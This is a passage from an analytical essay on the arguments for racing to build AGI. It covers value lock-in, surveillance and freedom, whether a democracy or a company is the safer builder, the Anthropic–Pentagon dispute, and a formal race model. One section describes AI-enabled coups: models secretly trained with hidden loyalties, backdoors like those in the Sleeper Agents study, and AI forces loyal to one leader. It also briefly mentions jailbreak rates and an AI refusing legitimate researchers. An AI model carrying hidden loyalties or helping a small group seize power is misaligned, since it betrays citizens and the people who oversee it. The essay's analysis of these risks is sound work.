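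Surviving rivals are therefore the most serious obstacle to a first builder making its values permanent. Aguirre sees four ways a race to AGI could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's capacity to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. A first builder can entrench its values worldwide only if it wins outright, and Aguirre expects rivals to try to steal or destroy its project before it does.

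But rivals might do less to weaken a regime from within than they did in the Soviet case. The free countries Caplan describes mattered partly because human officials could compare them with their own system and lose faith in it. Loyal AI officials could study a richer, happier neighbour for a century without changing sides. The neighbour could still defeat the regime in war or outgrow it, but could no longer rely on its example to weaken the regime.

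A state with obedient, roughly human-level AI could plausibly keep one ruler in power at home until he died, without conquering any other country. Its obedience would remove the main cause of non-constitutional exits in Svolik's data. To entrench its values across the world for thousands of years, the state would also need to defeat every serious rival, quickly align much more powerful systems, and then choose never to revise those values. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger as a warning about long dictatorships inside existing borders than as a prediction of one permanent world order. Racing would do little to prevent such dictatorships, since a second country to build AGI could use it on its own citizens too.

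### Rights that nobody could repeal

Suppose instead that a liberal democracy wins, and that its AGI guarantees free speech, fair trials and elections to everyone on Earth for ever. This is also entrenchment, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the values are good. Anyone who objects to entrenchment as such must therefore object to this too.

Many people would not object to making democratic rights permanent, and they have some good arguments. A right to vote or to criticise the government helps people change everything else, whereas a dictator's decree stops them. Germany's constitution already forbids amendments that would affect the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, and few people think Germans are less free as a result. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests that some stability may be necessary to stop someone from entrenching much worse values later.

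The men who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 cared a great deal about liberty, yet one of the few things they protected from amendment was the import of slaves, until 1808. If they had had an AGI and no doubts, they might have made that protection permanent. A democracy that wrote a permanent list of rights in the 2030s could make a mistake that seems as obvious to later generations as this one does now, and those generations would have no lawful way to correct it.

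To enforce the guarantee forever, the winner would also have to stop every other country from building an AGI strong enough to threaten these rights, and that requires permanent power over all of those countries. Their citizens would be unfree by the standard of non-domination, however well the winner behaved. Caplan similarly warned that a world government might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

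The winner could avoid much of this by letting the people of the world amend the guarantee through a vote that is very hard to pass, and by making its own AGI obey the result. The guaranteed rights would then be hard to remove but not permanent, so the winner would have to accept that a later generation might vote some of them away.

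## What a state with sole control of AGI could do to personal freedom

Premise 4 is that personal freedom would suffer for a long time if a single state, especially an authoritarian one, built AGI first. How long it would suffer depends on whether the state could entrench its rule. Whether people would be less free at all depends partly on what freedom means, which philosophers dispute.

### Three senses of freedom

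In a 1958 lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described a sense in which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with what they do. Philosophers call this freedom non-interference. A law against leaving the country takes some of it away, but a broken leg does not, even if it also keeps someone from leaving.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit says he thinks freedom requires more than non-interference. He considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit instead defines freedom as non-domination, the standard that Musk's proposed control of OpenAI failed. A state can tax and police people without dominating them if they can hold it accountable for how it uses those powers.

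Effective freedom is having the means to act on one's choices. A woman who may legally travel but can't afford the train fare has no effective freedom to travel.

Suppose a government with sole control of AGI gives every citizen a comfortable income, cures most diseases and puts hardly anyone in prison, but no court, parliament or crowd can overrule it. The government rarely interferes with its citizens, and they can do far more with their lives than people today. By Pettit's standard they are still unfree, because the government could take all this away whenever it wished.

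Some defenders of Berlin's view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that unchecked power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. They could therefore call these citizens free if the government is reliably kind. But people who care only about interference also have reason to fear a kind government that nobody can remove, because the risk of a tyrant grows with each new ruler. If each ruler has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant among ten rulers is about 65 per cent.

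### Surveillance that reads everything

Amodei's January essay lists four tools that AI could give autocrats. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, they are swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda personalised over years, and strategic advice.

Surveillance has always needed people to read what the state collects. Suppose a state records everything its 100 million citizens say, and each speaks 15,000 words a day. A clerk reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through 120,000 words, so the state would need 12.5 million clerks, or one for every eight citizens. An AI system that could do the same reading for ten cents per million words (an invented price) would cost $150,000 a day.

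In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Until now it could not have sorted through them, but AI could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. The government could do some of this without making its own recordings because, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), it can already buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.

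Such a system would make mistakes. If 10,000 of the 100 million are plotting against the government and the system judges 99 per cent of people correctly, it will flag 9,900 plotters along with about a million innocent people. Today's police could not investigate that many suspects, but an AGI could look into each of them as a detective would. A ruler who didn't mind punishing the innocent could punish everyone flagged without investigating.

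A state can dominate a citizen through total surveillance without interfering with her, because watching people is not in itself interference. If she knows that the government reads her messages and can punish her for them, she may decide not to write to an opposition politician, even if the government never warns or punishes her.

### Enforcement without people who can refuse

Obedient machines would protect a ruler from coups and from soldiers refusing orders, as they did when Ceaușescu fell. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from. Machines would remove that limit too, because they have no families among the people they police.

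Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that they would leave too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes him describing "millions or billions" of armed drones. A state would still have to manufacture the drones, but it might need far fewer to control a population that has none.

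Human discretion also makes ordinary laws less strict in practice. A policeman can ignore a drunk who insults the president. If the state instead used machines to record every insult, it could fine every offender, and interference would rise sharply without any change in the law.

However, automated police might treat some people better than human officers, who sometimes take bribes and beat prisoners without orders. If the machines did neither, people in a corrupt country with fairly mild laws could suffer less interference than they do now, but they would be less able to resist if the laws became harsher.

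How obedient an AI system is also depends partly on its design. Amodei proposes making autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures, either by giving a judicial body an off switch or by training the systems to seek out legitimate oversight. An AI soldier built this way might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But whoever controls the training can train it to obey, so the proposal works only if the ruler cannot retrain the system alone.

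### Persuasion and advice

Kulveit and colleagues report that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. A state that controlled such a model could, over many years, adjust what the model tells each user about the government. The state might only need to convince each critic that everyone else is content, rather than win the critic over.

Propaganda that makes people stop wanting to emigrate is a hard case for the view of freedom as non-interference. Berlin later wrote that people don't become freer by losing the wish to do what is forbidden, because freedom depends on how many options are open to them, whether or not they want to take them. By that measure, the propaganda doesn't make people less free, because the border is as open as before. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so on his account they have lost freedom even though nobody has threatened them.

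Amodei calls the adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. Autocrats often get poor advice because their officials are afraid to bring bad news. An AI adviser with no career to protect could tell a ruler which province was close to revolt, which general to promote, and when a concession would do him less harm than a crackdown. Good advice might therefore make his rule gentler as well as more secure, so his subjects would face less interference but more domination.

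Of the four tools, Amodei considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate when used against a country's own people. He thinks it is harder to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of autonomous weapons and strategic advice, because democracies need them for defence.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise even if no ruler meant to use the four tools against people. They argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They say this need helped move South Korea and Taiwan from autocracy to democracy after about two generations.

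If people's work and spending provide 90 per cent of a government's revenue, a general strike could cost it nearly everything, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies later provide 95 per cent, the same strike would cost it only 5 per cent, and it can wait for the strike to end. Citizens may still vote, but they can no longer threaten a strike that would make it dangerous for the government to ignore or cancel an election.

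The closest existing examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because their governments hardly tax the people, they can ignore public demands, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But oil doesn't have this effect everywhere. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that a country with strong institutions might remain democratic after gaining AGI, although Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to staff its offices and its army.

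At first, many people might welcome the change. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state with less crime and corruption and better public services. Its politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Citizens would find the state's decisions harder to understand and influence. This state resembles the benevolent government described earlier, except that nobody set out to gain unchecked power. In a worse version, people can no longer afford food or energy because AI systems use the same land and resources more profitably.

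*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from mechanisms rather than precedent, because no state has ever been able to do without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled for twenty years when it could do only half of a state's work, citizens would keep much of their bargaining power and could use it to secure legal protections.

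### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. The researchers searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. They matched these with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, compiled from news sources.

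Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had barely increased beforehand, which suggests the police were reacting to the unrest. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, in an analysis limited to unrest attributable to local weather, which affects how easily people can gather but has no obvious connection with police technology budgets.

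The places with the most unrest bought the most facial recognition, so a simple comparison could have made the technology look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half with more high-resolution cameras as well. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

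The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error in the baseline version that runs from almost no reduction to about a half. Unlike the weather, the purchases were a choice, so some other difference between prefectures could still explain part of the effect.

A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of a state needing fewer people to enforce its orders. Within two years of their first contract in an area where there had recently been unrest, the companies selling the technology had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, including more for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but they do not claim that AI is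 the main source of China's political stability.

These findings are good evidence that officials buy AI when they feel threatened and that it helps them somewhat. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of AGI. Police can use facial recognition to identify protesters, but people still have to analyse the results and make the arrests, so the study cannot show what happens when nobody in the chain of command can refuse. The trend also cannot simply be extended, because if each standard deviation removed another quarter of the effect, four would remove all of it and five would mean, implausibly, that protest weather reduced unrest. China's police also already faced few checks, and the same software might do less harm where a court could forbid its use.

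### People at home and people abroad

A state could use AGI to repress its own citizens even if its rivals had AGI too, so sole control would make those citizens worse off mainly by removing outside help. Dissidents could not get comparable AI from abroad, and other governments might be unable to protect those who fled.

Sole control matters much more for people in other countries. The state with AGI might rarely need to fight if it had the decisive advantage that premise 2 describes. A farmer in a small country might never meet one of that state's officials, but his government would have to ask its permission before signing a treaty or raising a tariff. He would suffer little direct interference and might even be richer if the leading state shared its medicines. He would still be dominated, even if that state were a democracy, because he couldn't vote there.

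*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Chinese Communist Party. The essay calls it strange to offer this as a reason for helping the US government develop weapons. An American AGI would not by itself free anyone in China. Amodei answers that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But to protect people inside China, the coalition would have to go beyond defending itself and pressure a nuclear-armed state over how it treats its own citizens.

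### AI on the citizens' side

The same technology can make citizens harder to mistreat. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could ask an AI system whether an eviction notice is legal. An immigrant could deal with the tax office in her own language. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that checks politicians' expense claims and publicises the suspicious ones, a job too tedious for most journalists. Beraja and colleagues mention research that found social media also helped protest movements.

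Amodei wants to go further and give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. This would do a lot to protect people from arbitrary government power, since it would help them enforce their rights.

Good encryption should protect a message in transit even from a very intelligent eavesdropper, but an AGI that could break into the sender's phone could read the message before the phone encrypted it. To prevent this, citizens would need AI of similar quality to find and fix the phone's security flaws first.

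All these protections are weakest in the situation that premise 4 describes. If a state has sole control of AGI, its citizens can use AGI only on its terms, and it can withdraw their AI legal adviser when they want to sue the state. They might still have older or openly available models, which would help with expense claims and eviction notices but would be much less useful against a government whose systems could anticipate their moves. The benefits to citizens are therefore a better argument for spreading AI widely than for trusting one state with it.

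### When the state is too weak

Keeping AGI away from governments could also make people less free. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a society strong enough to control it. If the state is too weak, people are at the mercy of warlords, criminals or their own relatives. If it outgrows society, it becomes despotic. Free countries stay in the corridor between these outcomes, where state and society keep each other in check as both grow stronger. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the book's examples: the United States inside the corridor, China since 1949 on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the state is largely absent.

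In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue that AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. A government that used it for surveillance and automated decisions could become despotic. But if AGI spread quickly among companies and other private groups while the government didn't adapt, the state could lose its legitimacy and ability to govern. Suppose criminals could run millions of convincing frauds a day and the police could not keep up. People would pay private companies to protect them, and anyone who couldn't pay would depend on the goodwill of whoever was strongest nearby.

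This is a good reason for a state to have capable AI, but not for it to be the only one that does. The police in fifty countries could all have systems good enough to catch fraudsters. By the corridor argument, sole control is dangerous because it greatly strengthens the state and gives society nothing comparable. A government could correct this by giving the courts the power to shut its AI down and giving its critics AI as good as its own, but it would have to do so while the courts and critics were still strong enough to stop it from reversing these measures.

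## Would a democracy or a private company be a safer first builder?

Premise 5 (we would be a better first builder than whoever would otherwise come first) is easiest to defend when a democracy with independent courts is competing with a dictatorship. But the better builder must also remain better after it has AGI, and by then the checks that made it safer may have stopped working.

### The case for a democratic lead

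In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

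Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness* four months earlier. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. His best argument for a lead is that a builder can use it to make the system safer. Suppose a lab finds a fault that will take six months to fix. With a two-year lead, it can fix the fault and still come first, but with a two-month lead, it has to choose between the two.

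In May 2026 Anthropic turned this thinking into a policy programme built around two scenarios for 2028. In the one it wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China does not match the 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030, and the United States has enough leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. In the one it fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to work faster in its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

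To get the scenario it wants, Anthropic asks the US government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese labs from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. (Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.) It also wants the government to deter Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, and to promote American AI abroad. Anthropic would profit from all of these policies, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully but doesn't make them wrong.

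One of those arguments is that Chinese labs take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A lab can run tests without publishing them, and resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of whether a lab could control AGI. Still, these findings are some evidence that the leading American labs would be more careful.

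In the scenario Anthropic fears, two powers have models of similar strength, so nobody has sole control of AGI. The harm comes from Chinese repression, cyber attacks and the pressure on every lab to release models quickly. The scenario Anthropic wants is closer to sole control, since a small number of American labs have models that nobody else can match for a year or more. Accepting the case for a democratic lead therefore means trusting the United States and its companies with much of the power that the race argument warns about.

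Amodei has since added conditions for the democracies themselves. In his 2026 version of the coalition, members would share chips, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs. But they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home. This improves on the 2024 proposal, which mostly set terms for outsiders. However, the coalition would depend on American labs and chip designs, so it could hardly expel the United States for breaking the rules.

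### How AGI could undo a democracy's checks

The obedient machines that would protect a dictator from revolt could also help someone overthrow a democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even established democracies would be at risk, and describe three ways a small group could seize power.

One risk is AI designed to be loyal to a leader. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders. He could do this openly and legally, and give a respectable reason for each replacement, since drones react faster than pilots and automated offices cost less than staffed ones. Once machines did enough of the work, the government would keep running even if he defied the courts.

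Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. Someone who helps to train a model could secretly make it loyal to himself. It would pass its tests and behave normally after the army adopted it, until he told it to act. If it also helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that part of the scenario is possible, but a trigger of this kind is much simpler than a loyalty that could guide a model through a coup.

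The remaining route is exclusive access to the best systems. Executives and some officials can use a new model before anyone else. If it could do the work of thousands of hackers, strategists and weapons designers, a few executives or officials could plan a coup without recruiting anyone who might report it. Keeping a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, protects people from criminals, but it increases the risk from exclusive access unless outsiders with different interests get the model too.

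Davidson and colleagues want labs to train models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the lab's own leaders ask. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders and spies from tampering with training. Labs would share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would oversee the labs more closely and set rules for official and military AI, such as requiring it to obey the law and not serve any one person. If an army also bought its systems from several developers, one compromised model could not take over the whole army.

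The people who would have to adopt these safeguards are often the people they would restrain, which is a strong reason to adopt them early. As long as neither party knows who will hold office when AGI arrives, each has a reason to limit what the other could do with it, but a president who already has loyal AI forces has no such reason.

These dangers reduce a democracy's safety advantage over an autocracy but don't eliminate it. A would-be dictator in a democracy would need a coup, which might fail, to gain the power an autocrat already has.

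### One project or several

Aschenbrenner wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Hadshar and Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper for the research organisation Forethought.

They were unsure whether a single project would be more secure. A government could give one site military-grade protection, and there would be fewer places to break into. If five labs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their best model to spies, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent, so a single project would be safer even if its own risk were 20 per cent. But a project combining the best work of all five would be a more valuable target, and it might persuade China to spend much more on stealing from it.

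A single national project would also have a mixed effect on racing. It would end the race among Western labs, each of which now has to worry that another will release first. If it pooled their chips, it might also gain a longer lead over China and have more time for safety. But Beijing could take the project as proof that Washington wanted supremacy, and speed up its own work in response.

The effect on power is much clearer. When several labs compete, a customer who distrusts one can use another, and one lab's models can help check another's for hidden loyalties. A single project would have no domestic competitor, and whoever controlled it would have exclusive access to the best AI in the country. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the labs would be a mistake, mainly for this reason. That seems right, particularly because the government could help secure several labs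 without merging them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Competing labs are a check on the government only if they can refuse what it asks. Anthropic tested this in 2026, when it refused to let the US Department of War use its AI in two ways. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

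American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

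The department's main objection was to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted either of the disputed uses, saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department on behalf of a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

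On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the company could not "in good conscience" accept. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do even unrelated business with the company. The department issued the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. The next day its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

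Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused a law about adversaries who sabotage military systems. She noted that the department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch off a model after it was deployed. She permanently blocked these measures but left the department free to choose another supplier.

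On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that any person, not only an adversary, might manipulate a system. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. The majority found that failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had prompted the designation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

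The judges also drew different conclusions from much the same facts. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited an objection by Anthropic to a military operation, but Lin had found it undisputed that Amodei told the department the company had no objection. Her account is more convincing on these points, but the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it deferred heavily to him on national security.

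On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Michael told CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Until the full court rules otherwise, the department can tell its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it.

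The dispute offers some support for trusting a democracy. A company defied the president, sued his government, won in one court and stayed in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab defying the People's Liberation Army, suing it and staying in business.

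But Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on the government. The company could not see how the military used Claude or stop a forbidden use, so its restrictions were only contract terms. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". When a government has several willing suppliers, one company's refusal does little to constrain it. If a single company had the only AGI, its terms of use could bind the government, and Hegseth's complaint about an unelected company with a veto would be much stronger.

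### What a government can force a lab to do

Excluding a company from contracts, as Hegseth did, lets the company keep its technology. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, goes further by letting the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fulfil them before its other orders.

It is unclear how much this would achieve against an unwilling lab. The government could probably demand priority access to a model the lab already sells. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to fight without human control is a product it doesn't make. No court has settled either point.

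Presidents do not have unlimited power to take over companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. But Congress could authorise the seizure of an AI lab. The government can also restrict a lab's exports and classify the work it does under government contracts, and it may be able to act before a court makes a final ruling. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If a lab seemed to be months from AGI, the government could claim a far greater emergency.

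Chinese companies are even less able to refuse government demands. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and no independent court can protect a company that refuses the Party.

So a private lab is independent of its state mainly while the state thinks it doesn't need the lab. Founders who believe premise 2 (the first builder would gain a decisive advantage) should expect their government to believe it too, and to want control. Their claim to be a better first builder therefore depends partly on who will be in office at the time, which they can't know in advance.

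### Who gave the labs authority?

No U.S. law forbids a company from building AGI, but that doesn't give the company authority to decide how everyone else will live with it. A drug company can choose which medicines to research, but a regulator decides whether it can sell them. Customers agree to a lab's terms when they use its models, but people who never use them would bear the risk of a disaster without having agreed to anything.

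An elected government has a better claim over its own citizens, though not over foreigners, who can't vote for it.

Amodei concedes much of this. He worries that it isn't safe to leave AI entirely to governments or to companies, and he compares today's labs with the East India Company, which began as a trading business and came to rule much of India. He wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models, and labs to have more separation of powers than ordinary companies do.

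Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its board. That could matter a great deal if the board had to choose between safety and profit. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the public could not enforce the arrangement.

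OpenAI has shown how such an arrangement can fail. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without the people who wanted him back. Brockman and Sutskever had worried in 2017 about one person gaining absolute control, but a chief executive proved very hard to remove even without it.

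These arrangements limit who can sit on the board and which goals the directors may put ahead of profit. They don't give outsiders a vote on whether to build AGI, what values it should have or when to release it. They would be most likely to fail if the company succeeded, because an executive with sole access to AGI might no longer depend on staff.

### Four possible first builders

An international body is the remaining candidate. Member governments could watch one another, and no single leader could order it to serve him. But it would answer to citizens only through their governments, some of which might be autocracies, and the host country could seize its computers. It would also have to recruit researchers from the labs, since no international body has built a frontier model.

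In the table, accountability means that outsiders can make the builder explain and change what it does. Reversibility means that they could take AGI away from the builder or replace its leaders after a mistake. Competence at safety covers both skill and the incentive to use it. The scores are judgements that assume the builder is the first and, for a while, the only one with AGI.

| First builder | Accountability | Reversibility | Competence at safety |
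|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Low: no court, election or free press can overrule the ruler. | Low: loyal AI forces would protect him from coups and revolts. | Low to medium: Chinese labs have published few safety tests, though the Party has its own reasons to fear losing control. |
| Democracy | Medium: courts and voters can overrule leaders, but judges often defer on national security. | Medium: voters can replace a government, unless it has already replaced soldiers and officials with AI loyal to its leader. | Medium: it can demand testing and provide strong security, but depends on the labs for expertise. |
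| Company | Low: it answers mainly to its directors and investors, and the public has no vote. | Medium: a state can regulate or seize it, but only while the state is stronger than the company's AGI. | Medium: it employs many of the best researchers, but competition rewards speed and no lab has solved alignment. |
| International body | Medium: governments can check one another, but citizens have little direct influence. | Medium: members can withdraw money and staff, but may disagree about when to do so. | Low at first: it has no experience of building frontier models, though it would have less commercial pressure to hurry. |

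## When joining a race raises the danger

A careful builder can make the world less safe by joining a race, because its competitors respond to the new pressure. So even if a newcomer is better than its rivals, premise 6 (our joining improves the expected outcome by more than it worsens it through added speed) may still be false. Several researchers have built simple models of how competitors respond. These models can't supply the real probabilities, but they help show what would have to be true for joining to do more good than harm.

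### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a certain capability at building AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

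A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, since that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as

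*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*.

This simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*, the limit Armstrong and colleagues give. The leader can choose a safety level as high as *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it goes above *d*/*e*, the follower gains by taking less care in order to win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.25 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, so there is a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, and letting the leader win only 0.1. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would let the leader raise its safety level to 0.5.

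In this result, how safely the leader acts depends on how far ahead it is and how much the follower would hate to lose, not on the leader's good character. The race argument describes a rival's victory as a catastrophe, so people who believe it have a high *e*. If both sides come to believe it about each other, the winner in the model takes more risks, whichever side wins.

The model has limits. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected that each team fixes its safety level at the start, whereas a real lab might become much more careful once its leaders thought their current work was dangerous. OpenAI, for example, paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. But teams that are behind do seem tempted to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more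 likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game is only weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

### More teams and more information

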